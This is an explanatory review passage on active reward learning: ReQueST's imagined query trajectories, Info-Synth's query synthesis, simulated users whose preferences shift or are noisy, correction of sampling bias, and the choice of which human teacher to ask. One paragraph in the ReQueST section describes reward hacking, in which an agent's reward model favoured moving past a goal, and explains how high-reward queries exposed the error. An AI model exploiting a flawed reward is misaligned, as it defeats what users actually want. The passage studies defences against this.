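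The system first explores its environment at random, without the user, and learns which starting situations are common and what each action leads to. (It may do some harm at this stage, but it can reuse the resulting model for many tasks.) The model lets it generate *trajectories*, which are sequences of situations and actions, and estimate how probable each one is. It then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

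$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here *J* is an acquisition function, *p*(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the model, and λ sets the weight on realism. The search starts from some trajectory and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the total. When the situations are images, the system compresses each one into a few numbers and adjusts those instead of the pixels.

After the user labels the result, the system retrains an ensemble of four networks on all the labels so far and generates new queries. This continues until the user is satisfied with the reward model. The system acts only after this, using its model of the environment to plan ahead and choose the actions with the highest predicted reward.

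The ideal acquisition function would be the value of information, but nobody can calculate it here because the designer may not know yet where the machine will work. ReQueST instead uses four simpler scores and generates one trajectory for each score in every round. The examples in the table come from a driving game in which the car should cover new road and stay off the grass.

| Trajectory the system looks for | Purpose | Example from the driving game |
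|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain: the networks disagree most about it | Get labels likely to change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Find behaviour that the model wrongly considers good | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour, which are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
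| Most novel: furthest from those already labelled | Cover the range of behaviour while the uncertainty estimates are still poor | The car stays still, because most earlier examples show it moving |

The second kind guards against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high predicted reward without doing what the user wants. In one test, an agent had to find a goal on a square map, and the first examples showed it moving up and to the right before reaching the goal. The reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards further in that direction, past the goal, so its highest-reward queries landed in the far corner of the map. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before the agent acted on it.

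Reddy and colleagues illustrate the search with the trolley problem. Suppose the ensemble has just two networks, one for each of the train driver's possible reward functions. They make the same predictions in every common situation, so those situations score 0 for uncertainty. In a rare dilemma, one network predicts with certainty that diverting the train is good and the other that it is unsafe. ReQueST's measure of disagreement is then ln 2, or 0.69. If this dilemma is a thousand times rarer than an ordinary junction, its log probability is lower by ln 1000, or 6.9. The system therefore asks about the dilemma only if λ is below about 0.1. With a higher λ, it asks about an ordinary junction and gets no new information from the answer.

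The trolley problem was an illustration, and no experiment tested it. The example also depends on the ensemble containing both views. If the ensemble lacked one of them, only the search for novelty would be likely to find the dilemma.

### How ReQueST performed

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, with three random seeds for each. The baselines used feedback only on what happened when the agent acted in the training environment, either at random or by pursuing the reward it had learned so far. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as theirs.

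In the first task, the system had to recognise handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test contained only 0 to 4. ReQueST could ask about the test digits because the researchers had trained its image model on all ten digits. The baseline could not ask about them, so it is unsurprising that ReQueST did better.

The navigation task was similarly lopsided. The agent started training in the lower left of the map, near the goal and far from a trap in the upper right, but in the test it started in the upper right and had to get round the trap. The baselines rarely went near the trap in training, so they didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST, which could ask about any point on the map, recognised all the unsafe states without visiting any of them, and its agent never entered the trap. The agent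 didn't always reach the goal, though. In Leike and Reddy's plots, its success rate mostly varies between about 60% and 80%.

ReQueST still outperformed the baselines in the driving game, which was a fairer comparison because training and test began from the same range of situations. The baselines' queries were too similar and rarely showed the car off the road, so their reward models were poor at distinguishing good driving from unsafe driving.

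When Reddy and colleagues made training and test conditions the same in the first two tasks, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. Real experience is more useful than imagined experience if the system will later face similar situations. The case for inventing options is therefore strongest when a system will face situations it can't safely or easily encounter in training.

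They also compared ReQueST with a system that drew random trajectories from the same model of the environment. This separates the benefit of generating trajectories from the benefit of choosing which ones to generate. ReQueST learned faster on the digits and the map, and did significantly better in the driving game, so choosing the queries also helped.

No single kind of query was best in every task. Removing the most uncertain queries hurt performance on the digits and the map. In the driving game, removing the lowest-reward queries caused the greatest loss. Novel queries helped with the digits at first but later wasted labels, because images that were far apart by the system's measure often looked like the same digit.

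### Realism against informativeness

The best value of λ also differed from task to task.

| Task | λ in the main experiments | How test situations compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 for uncertain queries, 0.01 for novel ones | Different digits |
| Navigation | 0 | Opposite corner of the map |
| Driving game | Infinite | Same range of situations |

An infinite λ requires every step to follow from the one before as the model predicts, while a λ of 0 allows impossible jumps, such as from the agent's corner of the map straight into the trap. The navigation result is weak evidence because the researchers tried only these two extremes and had designed the task so that 0 would work and infinity would not. Together, though, the results fit the sensible rule that the more the test differs from training, the less a query should have to resemble the training data.

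Realism is also meant to keep queries understandable, but these experiments barely test this. The simulated user for the digits was a program that labelled each image by finding the most similar examples in a labelled collection. It would return a digit even for a grainy smudge. The simulated user on the map needed only the agent's coordinates. Neither could be confused, so the only drawback of a strange query was its irrelevance to the test. With real people the best λ would probably be higher, but these results can't show by how much.

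In the driving game, Reddy and colleagues found that their search produced incomprehensible trajectories even when λ was high. The trajectories made more sense only after the researchers started each one from a real situation and restricted the search further. They could see the problem by looking at the queries, but the simulated user's score might not have revealed it.

### Info-Synth

ReQueST searches for a good query by trial and improvement, whereas Info-Synth, from *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* by Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, calculates most of the query directly. Info-Synth treats each option as a point in a space where similar options are close together. The user is a point, *w*, in the same space and prefers whichever option is nearer. Unlike a weighted sum, this *ideal point model* can represent the user who likes the mixed reply about the cake best.

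The usual way to add human error is to put the difference between the user's squared distances to the two options into the Bradley-Terry formula. But this difference keeps growing as the options move apart on either side of the user, so the model always favours more extreme pairs. Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser (2019), in *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features*, criticised this property and used a formula in which only the boundary halfway between the options matters. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, let the error level depend on how far apart the options are.

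Info-Synth assumes that people find a comparison hard if the options are nearly identical, and also if they are so different that there is no common ground for comparing them. Its error therefore grows with the options' distance from the user. The probability of choosing *a* over *b* is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>), where

$$f = \frac{\lVert w-b\rVert^2 - \lVert w-a\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-a\rVert^4 + \lVert w-b\rVert^4}}$$

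and σ₀ sets the overall level of error. If both options are very far away, their distances are almost equal in proportion, *f* is close to 0, and the choice becomes a coin toss.

The system's belief about *w* is a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which gives its spread in each direction. Information gain is the system's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's uncertainty about it. The best pair of options follows from this in three steps.

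First, the midpoint of the pair should be at μ. Each possible user has an equally likely counterpart directly across μ, who would then make the opposite choice with the same probability. The two answers are equally likely overall, so the system's uncertainty about the answer reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

The second step is to choose a direction. Write the options as *a* = μ + *ru* and *b* = μ − *ru*, where *u* is a direction and *r* is half the distance between them, and let *S* = *w* − μ be the user's position relative to the centre. The formula becomes

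$$f = \frac{4r\,u^{\top}S}{\sigma_0\sqrt{2\left(\lVert S\rVert^2 + r^2\right)^2 + 8r^2\left(u^{\top}S\right)^2}}$$

For a given *r*, the user's choice becomes more certain as *u*ᵀ*S* moves away from 0, meaning the user is further from the boundary between the options. The pair should therefore lie along the direction in which the cloud is widest, the principal eigenvector of Σ, since users along it tend to be furthest from the boundary. Canal and colleagues had already used these first two steps, as had Chumbalov and colleagues.

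The last step sets the distance. When *r* is tiny, the top of the fraction almost vanishes. When *r* is huge, the top grows in proportion to *r* but the bottom grows with *r*². Replacing the terms that depend on the user by their averages gives an approximate answer. If *T* is the total variance, meaning the sum of the variances in all directions, the best *r* is the one that minimises *r* + *T*/*r*, which is

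$$r = \sqrt{T}$$

The system starts from this value and then searches numerically for the best *r*, because it also depends on σ₀.

### A worked case

Suppose an assistant rates its replies for frankness and length, each from 0 to 100. Its estimate of the user's ideal is around 50 on both, with a standard deviation of 12 for frankness and 5 for length. The estimate is more uncertain for frankness, so the two replies should differ in frankness and have the same length. The variances, 144 and 25, add up to 169, so *r*, the square root of the total, is 13. The assistant should compare a reply with a frankness of 63 to one with a frankness of 37, both with a length of 50.

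The table compares this pair with three others at σ₀ = 0.3. The middle columns are for a user whose true ideal is 62 for frankness and 55 for length. The last column averages over all the users the assistant considers possible.

| Pair | Difference in squared distance | Chance that this user picks the nearer reply | Information gain (bits, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankness 51 or 49 | 48 | 66% | 0.1 |
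| Frankness 63 or 37 | 624 | 96% | 0.6 |
| Frankness 100 or 0 | 2,400 | 87% | 0.3 |
| Length 63 or 37 | 260 | 84% | 0.3 |

The usual formula depends only on the difference in squared distance, so it would predict the clearest answer for the most extreme pair. Info-Synth's formula favours the moderate one. (The numerical search would move the replies slightly closer together, but the improvement is tiny.)

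The best question changes as answers come in. Suppose the assistant now estimates the ideal frankness at 62, with a standard deviation of 3, and has learned nothing more about length. Length is then more uncertain than frankness, and the total variance has fallen to 34. Both options in the next pair should have a frankness of 62, and their lengths should be about 56 and 44.

Learning is slower in more dimensions, however well the system chooses its questions. Canal and colleagues prove a lower limit on any method's average error when the user could be anywhere in a *d*-dimensional cube. Expressed as a distance, this limit halves with every *d* answers. Halving it takes two answers in this two-dimensional example, but 128 answers in 128 dimensions.

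### From an ideal pair to real texts

A robot can directly use the numbers Info-Synth generates, for example as steering settings. Text is harder to generate this way, because a point in the space is a list of numbers that may not match any text. The system then has to find a pair of real texts close to the ideal pair.

Nadagouda and colleagues look for the best pair of real texts instead of separately choosing the text nearest to each ideal point. If the texts were chosen separately, one might be too frank and the other too long, so comparing them would no longer test frankness alone. The search has two stages. A rough score first filters out most of the available pairs, and the system then calculates the actual information gain of those that remain.

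In spaces with few dimensions, the rough score estimates how much information the system loses as the options move away from the ideal pair in each direction. This calculation is too slow for texts, so there the system scores a pair of texts *a* and *b* by

$$\sum_i \frac{(m_i-\mu_i)^2}{\Sigma_{ii}} + c\,\lVert (a-b) - 2r\,u\rVert^2$$

where *m* is the midpoint of the pair and *c* is a weight. Lower scores are better. The first term penalises a midpoint that is off centre, but forgives errors in directions where the system is still unsure. In the worked case, a midpoint that is 7 points off in frankness costs 49/144, or 0.34, while one that is only 4 points off in length costs 16/25, or 0.64. The second term penalises pairs that differ in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. The researchers gave it a low weight, because a strict rule about distance could leave too few pairs to choose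 from.

The test used summaries of Reddit posts. A language model turned each post and its summary into 512 numbers, which the researchers reduced to 128. The main result comes from one person, picked at random, who answered 1,874 comparisons. An appendix adds two more people, who answered 1,010 and 837. Info-Synth predicted their preferences about as well as a method that calculated the information gain of every available pair, and it chose each question much faster. Stricter filtering made it faster still, but it then needed somewhat more answers to reach the same accuracy.

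This test used people's recorded answers, which makes it more realistic than a purely simulated test. But the system could ask only about pairs that the person had already judged, so nobody saw an invented text. The result is about saving computation, and it doesn't show that inventing options saves people's time.

### Results with invented points and robot settings

Info-Synth could use its ideal pairs directly in the other experiments. Over five trials of 100 questions on artificial data, it located the simulated user more accurately than random pairs did. It was also more accurate than the method of Chumbalov and colleagues when answers were noisy, and about as accurate when answers were almost perfect. Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the older method was not designed for their formula.

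They also tested the methods for matching an ideal pair to existing items. With 500 items, searching among the nearest neighbours of each ideal point worked as well as scoring whole pairs. With 100 items, the neighbour method stopped improving after a while, but scoring whole pairs did as well as checking every pair and took less time.

Their robot experiment involved three settings that control how a simulated wheeled robot follows a path. Info-Synth did best in every version, although choosing from a pool sometimes came close. The paper argues that engineers need such a method because they judge a robot's movement by qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether it is "too jittery". The simulated engineer, however, judged only how far the robot strayed from its path, with some random error. Engineers who cared only about that could program the goal directly, without asking anyone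 for preferences.

Invented options don't always beat existing ones. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a controller for three weights joined by springs. The simulated user preferred whichever motion settled sooner. One method picked pairs of motions from a pool of 280, favouring pairs where the preference was uncertain and that were unlike those already labelled. The other generated a new starting position and compared the latest controller with a randomly chosen earlier one.

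After 20 starting labels and 20 chosen questions, both methods did about as well as a controller trained on all 300 available labels. Over 200 starting positions, the simulated user preferred the pool method's controller to the controller trained on all the labels 101 times, and preferred the inventing method's controller to it 98 times. The average settling time was 8.5 steps with the pool, 9.6 with invented motions, and 8.9 with all the labels. El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that the inventing method has no term that makes it explore, so it can get stuck on one kind of solution.

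These figures also understate how many questions a real person would face. In every round, the researchers trained two versions of the controller and used the true settling times to decide which to keep. They note that in practice a person would have to make that choice, but they don't count it among the 20 questions.

### Could a person answer?

A simulated user can answer any question its program accepts as input, so it is a poor test of invented options, whose particular risk is that people may not understand them. Info-Synth's formula accounts for the difficulty of comparisons, but it measures difficulty only by the distance between the options, so two texts could be the ideal distance apart and still be gibberish. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later tried ReQueST with people, and they say in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) that imagined scenes must be high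 quality for people to give meaningful feedback on them.

The formula's central assumption also needs testing on people. Nadagouda and colleagues state that people answer most confidently when two options are neither too similar nor too different, but they don't measure anyone's confidence. Some very different options are easy to compare, such as a good meal and a spoiled one. If the assumption is wrong, Info-Synth will avoid some of the questions people can answer most easily, and tests on simulated users built on the same formula won't reveal the mistake.

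These tests also cannot show whether people judge an imagined situation as they would a real one, because the same reward function determines both the simulated user's answers and the final score.

Language models can simulate users more flexibly than a formula can, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) argues that such simulators rest on untested assumptions about how closely they resemble people. It also finds that one benchmark, which scores an AI agent by whether it leaves a database in exactly the right state, produces scores largely unrelated to people's judgments of how good the agent is.

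Some findings from simulated users carry over to real people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It matched or beat earlier methods with simulated ratings, and in a study with people it beat the main earlier method for learning from ratings, even though the participants differed considerably. But the method learns from behaviour that a robot has already produced, so the participants did not have to interpret options invented to be informative.

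## Simulated users: shifting, noisy and mismatched preferences

The simulated users in the tests of ReQueST and Info-Synth had fixed values. Real people change their minds, answer carelessly and weigh things in ways that a simple model can't express. Researchers can build these faults into simulated users one at a time and measure how much each harms active learning.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested active learning on simulated users making moral choices, such as which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient is a list of features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. The standard simulated user gives each feature a random weight between −1 and 1 and prefers the patient with the higher weighted sum. The researchers varied the number of features from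 3 to 15 and the number of questions from 5 to 50. They ran 50 simulated users in each setting and tested the learned model on 1,000 new comparisons.

They compared three ways of choosing which pair to ask about. One chose pairs at random. A *version-space* method chose the pair that its current estimate put closest to a tie. A Bayesian method chose the pair with the highest information gain. Both active methods chose each question from 1,000 random pairs, and all three methods fitted the same kind of linear model to the answers, so any difference came from the questions. When the users had none of the faults, both active methods beat random questions in every case.

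### Preferences that change midway

In the main tests, each user's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some users kept only the feature that had mattered most to them. Others started with one feature and later considered all of them. In the most drastic change, users switched to new random weights.

With 5 features, the Bayesian method recovered well. When users simplified after 10 answers, it outperformed random questions again within about 10 more. After a complete switch, this took up to 20. With 10 features, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. If users simplified after 20 or 30 answers, the poor performance lasted for the rest of the 50 questions. Keswani and colleagues expect active learning to recover eventually, but people use it when they can't ask many questions.

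Outdated answers harm all three methods because the model gives them as much weight as new ones. If a user's values change after 30 of 50 answers, 60% of the data is outdated. The active methods are harmed further because they also use outdated answers to choose what to ask next.

In the cake example, suppose a user picks the frank reply about the dry cake five times, which raises the assistant's belief that they lean towards frankness to 99.3%. The question about the ruined wedding cake was expected to yield 0.71 bits at the start, and now less than 0.03. If the user's taste then flips, an active learner is unlikely to ask that question, because it favours questions whose answers seem less certain. A learner that asks at random will still ask it sometimes. With more features, there are more such conclusions to undo and fewer answers available for each.

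Milder changes did less damage. When users kept their four most important features instead of one, both active methods recovered and beat random questions.

Some randomness in a system's choices can also help it recover when a user's preferences change. *PEARL* (2026) describes a recommender that explores more when its predictions are wrong. After 500 interactions, the researchers inverted the tastes of all ten simulated users. The recommender then scored 0.848, against 0.711 for one that always followed its current best guess. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises reviews for a particular reader. When a simulated reader's interest moved from one aspect to another, a version that selected its material partly at random recovered better than one with a deterministic rule. Both systems learned from reactions to their recommendations, so the results may not fully apply to systems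 that choose questions to gain information.

### Values the model can't express

Keswani and colleagues also simulated users whose values didn't fit a weighted sum. Some followed if-then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 without caring about their exact age. For others, one feature affected the weight of another, so dependants might count for more if the patient was young. A third group used information the system didn't have.

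Active learning helped less as users departed further from the model. It still beat random questions after 30 comparisons when only a few features interacted. With users who followed if-then rules, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead when there were many features, but with few features both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Missing information reduced every method's accuracy and narrowed the gap between the methods.

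A wrong model does double damage in active learning, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski explain in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), because the system uses it both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions. They split the resulting error into parts. Let *f*\* be the truth, *f̄* the best approximation the model could ever reach, and *f̂* what the system has learned so far. Averaged over the cases where the system will work, the squared error is

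$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

No amount of data changes the first term. The second measures how far the system still is from the best approximation. The third depends on whether the two errors are in the same direction. For example, suppose the best approximation rates a patient 2 points too high. If the system's estimate is 1 point above that approximation, the squared error is 9, but if it is 1 point below, the squared error is 1.

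Tang and colleagues therefore give higher scores to questions that are informative, that resemble the cases the system will face, and whose answers are likely to push the estimate against the model's built-in error. Their method outperformed methods that selected questions only for being informative, only for being representative, or for both. However, their analysis covers numerical measurements, not choices between options.

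### Noise in the answers and noise in the values

A user can be inconsistent in two ways. With *response noise*, the user's weights stay fixed, but a random amount with standard deviation σ is added to the difference in reward before the user chooses. With *preference noise*, the weights vary around their usual values from one question to the next.

Response noise did less harm. The Bayesian method beat random questions even at high noise levels, and at σ = 2 it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The version-space method lost its advantage as the noise grew, probably because it selects near-ties, where a little noise can change the answer. Under preference noise, both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level.

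The mathematics suggests a reason. If Δ is the list of differences between two patients' features and *d* is the number of features, the standard deviation of the noise in the reward difference is

$$\sigma \;\text{ for response noise,}\qquad \frac{\sigma\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt d}\;\text{ for preference noise}$$

Response noise stays the same whatever the options, so a user still gives reliable answers about pairs that are far apart in value. Preference noise grows with the differences between the patients. Doubling every difference doubles both the gap in reward and the noise, so the system can't get a more reliable answer by making the same contrast more extreme.

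The simulations also exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of noise. Because the features ranged from 1 to 10, the same σ produces about four times as much noise in the choice between two random patients when it applies to the weights. Some of the extra harm from noise in the weights therefore comes from there being more of it.

The researchers also let the noise fade as users answered more questions, as it might for someone getting used to a task. This greatly improved active learning's results under response noise, but under preference noise active learning still helped only when the noise was small. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) that real people changed 6% to 20% of their answers to repeated kidney questions, but that range includes careless answers as well as changes of mind.

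### Chosen questions are not a fair sample

Active learning distorts the data even when the user is consistent. Suppose 10 of 100 possible questions about cakes concern disasters and the other 90 concern ordinary cakes. A reward model predicts the wrong answer for 40% of the disasters and 10% of the ordinary cakes, so its true error rate is 13%. If the assistant asks about disasters half the time because they are more informative, the reward model's error rate on the questions asked is about 25%. Training a model to reduce that figure gives disasters too much weight.

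Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving each answer a weight. Suppose the system asks *M* questions from a pool of *N*, and *q* is the probability with which it picked its *m*th question from those that were left. The weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q} - 1\right)$$

Each disaster has a 5% chance of being the assistant's first question, and each ordinary cake has a chance of about 0.6%. If the assistant asks ten questions in total, the first answer gets a weight of 0.27 if it is about a disaster and 1.73 if it is about an ordinary cake. If every question is equally likely, all the weights are 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted error rate is right on average, provided the system didn't train the model on the same answers.

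The proof also requires every remaining question to have some chance of selection. A system that always selects the highest-scoring question breaks this condition, and no weighting can correct for questions it would never select. Farquhar and colleagues suggest converting the scores into probabilities, or asking a random question some of the time. The method also requires the selection probabilities, which are available when a system chooses the questions but usually not when people do.

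Correcting the bias doesn't always produce a better model. When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, the uncorrected line gave too much weight to unusual points. The corrected line was close to the one they would have got by labelling the whole pool. But when they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, the correction made it slightly less accurate.

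They explain this by *overfitting*. A flexible network learns accidental details of its training data, so its error rate looks lower on that data than it really is. Active learning picks hard cases, which makes the error rate look higher. The two biases partly cancel, so correcting for the choice of hard cases leaves the bias from overfitting. Reward models for language are also large neural networks, so the correction may not improve their training. Using the weights to test a finished model on new answers is much safer.

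Some statisticians would question whether this bias needs correcting. David MacKay, a pioneer of Bayesian methods for neural networks, noted it in 1992 but dismissed it, because in Bayesian reasoning the meaning of an answer doesn't depend on why somebody asked the question. Farquhar and colleagues object that this assumes the model is right. That assumption can easily fail, as it did with the users who followed if-then rules.

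### Choosing whom to ask

So far, one user has answered every question, but in practice developers collect answers from many people and usually train on them as if they came from one person. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2026) that several well-known language-model projects did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

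*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that asking a less reliable person is often better than asking the most reliable one available. Each *teacher*, meaning a person who answers questions, has a rationality β. This is the inverse of the temperature, so the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the difference in reward by β.

Suppose an assistant doesn't know which of two replies is better, but knows that they differ in value by 1. A teacher who never errs provides a full bit of information, while a teacher with β = 1 provides only 0.16 bits. Now suppose the assistant knows that A is better, but not whether by 1 or by 3. The perfect teacher picks A either way, so the answer provides no information. The teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the answer provides about 0.07 bits.

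Barnett and colleagues tested this with simulated restaurant recommendations. The system had to learn how much weight to give cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. For each of 100 random pairs of restaurants, it chose one of 21 teachers to ask, with β spread evenly from 0 to 4. It picked the teacher whose answer should most reduce the expected error in its belief. This beat always asking the most rational teacher, choosing a teacher at random, and always choosing β = 1. The system began with highly rational teachers to find out which restaurants were better, then moved to less rational ones as it tried to learn by how much.

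The result relies heavily on the choice model. Mistakes reveal the size of a difference only if people make more of them when the options are closer in value. If a teacher makes mistakes because they are tired, the system will wrongly treat the options as nearly equal. The system also needs the correct β, because the formula contains only the product of β and the difference in reward. If it uses β = 1 for a teacher whose true β is 0.5, it will estimate a difference of 3 as 1.5.

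### Active Teacher Selection

Barnett and colleagues' system only had to learn, and it looked just one answer ahead. Freedman and colleagues also give their system a task, and each question it asks lowers its score. In their model, the *hidden utility bandit*, the system can either take one of several actions at each step or ask a teacher about a random pair of items. Each action produces an item, such as a paper on a particular kind of topic. The system sees the item but not its value to the user. It aims to collect as much total value as possible, with later value counting for less.

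Active Teacher Selection keeps a belief about the value of the items and about which items each action tends to produce. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and takes the step with the highest expected total. It can therefore ask a question that is useful only in combination with later ones, and it can start working before it has finished learning.

In the main test, the system recommended papers from three conferences to a student. It could ask three professors which kinds of paper were more relevant. One answered at random, one had a β of 0.01, and one had a β of 50. Over 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, Active Teacher Selection earned more reward and estimated the papers' values more accurately than systems that explored for a fixed period and then stopped learning. A version that could decide when to ask, but not whom, typically failed to identify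 the best conference.

The subtle benefit of noisy teachers probably contributed little to this. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the better conference depends on whether application papers are worth 6 or 8. With a β of 0.01, that difference changes how often the professor prefers such papers by only about half a percentage point. Telling the two cases apart with 95% reliability would take around 100,000 answers. The system more likely gained by avoiding two professors whose answers were useless or nearly useless. The fixed-schedule systems relied on the professor with a β of 0.01, which put them at a serious disadvantage.

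A second task used medical tests as the teachers. The system had to find the better of two COVID-19 vaccines while keeping infections low, and could pay for symptom surveys, antigen tests or PCR tests. Active Teacher Selection found the better vaccine with few tests. A system that gave out the options at random and never tested anyone didn't learn which vaccine worked better, but it earned slightly more on average because testing was so expensive.

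Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate reliability by asking different teachers about the same pair. If the better item is known, and a teacher picks the worse one with probability *P*, then β is proportional to

$$\ln\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

A teacher who is right 95% of the time therefore has about three times the β of one who is right 73% of the time. These accuracies give only the ratio between the two β values unless the difference in reward is known.

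The method assumes that all teachers share the same values and differ only in reliability. If their values differ, the system treats someone with unusual values as unreliable and stops asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability scores could correlate with education or cultural background, and suggest auditing the scores for bias. Their method also works only on small problems, because it tracks exact probabilities over a limited list of possible values.

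### Design rules

These results support a few precautions, although nobody has yet tested them together, and Keswani and colleagues say that studies with people are still needed. The least demanding is to choose some questions at random. If one question in ten is random, this takes only 5 of 50 answers. Random questions can reveal that a preference the system treated as settled has changed. They also give every question some chance of being selected, which Farquhar's correction requires. Designers can also reserve the random questions as a fair sample for testing the model.

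A system should also repeat some earlier questions, with the options in a different order so that people are less likely to remember their answers. If answers change within a single session, the cause is probably noise. If they change more often between sessions than within them, the person's values may have shifted.

For users whose values may shift, Keswani and colleagues suggest weighting each answer in inverse proportion to its age. If a user changes after 30 of 50 answers, this cuts the outdated answers' share of the total weight from 60% to 20%. But if the user never changed, the 50 weighted answers provide only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, so it makes sense to check the repeated questions for signs of change before discounting old answers.

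They also suggest letting the model include interactions between features, with a penalty that removes interactions the data doesn't support. The random questions can show whether the richer model predicts better.

When several people answer, asking each person the same question more than once helps to distinguish unreliable answers from disagreement between people. Someone who gives the same unusual answer every time probably has different values, and a system that treats those answers as noise will learn to ignore them.

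## Studies with people answering machine-made questions

Eric Baum and Kevin Lang found that invented questions worked well when a neural network answered them, but not when people did. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, they trained networks to imitate another neural network, which supplied all the labels. On the larger problems, ordinary training got stuck and accounted for only 90% of the training data after 150 hours of computing. With invented queries, they could learn functions far more complicated than those for which Baum had proved the method would work.

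In 1992 they had people label invented handwritten characters instead. The attempt failed, and many of the images were the meaningless hybrids that Settles describes. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and says people gave very inconsistent answers about it. It adds that this is normal, because people are usually inconsistent about exactly where one concept ends and another begins.

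A better image generator would remove the meaningless pictures, but a perfectly drawn character halfway between a 5 and a 7 would still be hard to classify and useful to ask about. A learner that can invent examples can keep testing the middle of the range where the boundary might be, and each correct answer halves that range. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) discusses how large this advantage can be. When the task is to find a straight line that separates two kinds of point on a plane, the error can fall exponentially with the number of invented queries, but only polynomially with queries from a pool. For example, making the error a thousand times smaller takes ten more answers if each answer halves it, but a thousand times as many answers if the error is inversely proportional to their number. However, the faster method relies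 on correct answers about points close to the line, where people are least reliable.

Angluin and colleagues responded by letting the labeller say "I don't know". In one version of their model, the learner can then give those cases any label, since nobody could say what a blur between a 5 and a 7 should be. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) analyses labellers whose answers near the boundary between classes can be arbitrary and even contradict each other. It proves that a real example can replace an invented one if the two are similar enough, because their labels can then differ only in the region where the method already tolerates any answer. People would then see only real characters, but the pool of real examples has to contain a close enough match.

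### Rating the difficulty of a robot's questions

Bıyık and colleagues asked people whether questions chosen for information gain were easier to answer than those chosen for volume removal, the score that can favour identical options. Fifteen people answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. Twelve answered questions about a real robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. Before each task, participants ranked the relevant features by importance, to encourage them to be consistent. They then compared 30 pairs of movements in random order, half chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen each pair.

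After every question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. They also reported whether they could tell the two movements apart. Volume removal produced several pairs they couldn't distinguish, and the difference between the methods was statistically significant in both simulated tasks but not with the real robot.

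To check what the system had learned, the researchers showed each participant two final movements in the simulated tasks, each optimised for the reward function that one of the two methods had learned. Participants significantly preferred the movement from the information gain method. The researchers left out the real robot because optimising its movements would have taken too long.

The claim that information gain learns faster comes from simulated users. In the driving task, they chose the worse option 3.5 times on average with information gain and 5.3 times with volume removal. Researchers can't count a real person's mistakes this way because they don't know the person's reward function. The participants' ratings and final preferences agree with the simulations, but they don't show how many questions information gain would save a person. The participants also didn't answer any randomly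 chosen questions, so the study doesn't show that either method is better than choosing questions at random.

### Asking about what the person forgot to teach

People who teach a robot by demonstration can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing it how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use these gaps in attention to decide what the robot should ask.

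The reward function is a weighted sum of features. An earlier method uses patterns in the person's demonstrations to detect which features they taught well and which they neglected. A language model identifies which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then starts asking questions with a different prior for each kind of feature.

| Kind of feature | Example | Starting belief about its weight |
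|---|---|---|
| Taught well | Distance from the laptop | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | Distance from the person | No estimate, so the answers have to settle it |
| Irrelevant | Distance from an apple | Close to zero |

How close to zero the weight is kept depends on the language model's confidence that the feature is irrelevant. The researchers ask the model about each feature ten times. If *c* is the share of answers that call the feature irrelevant, and τ is the typical precision (one divided by the variance) of the weights for well-taught features, the irrelevant feature's weight has precision *c*τ. For example, if nine of the ten answers call the feature irrelevant and τ is 20, the precision is 18 and the standard deviation is about 0.24.

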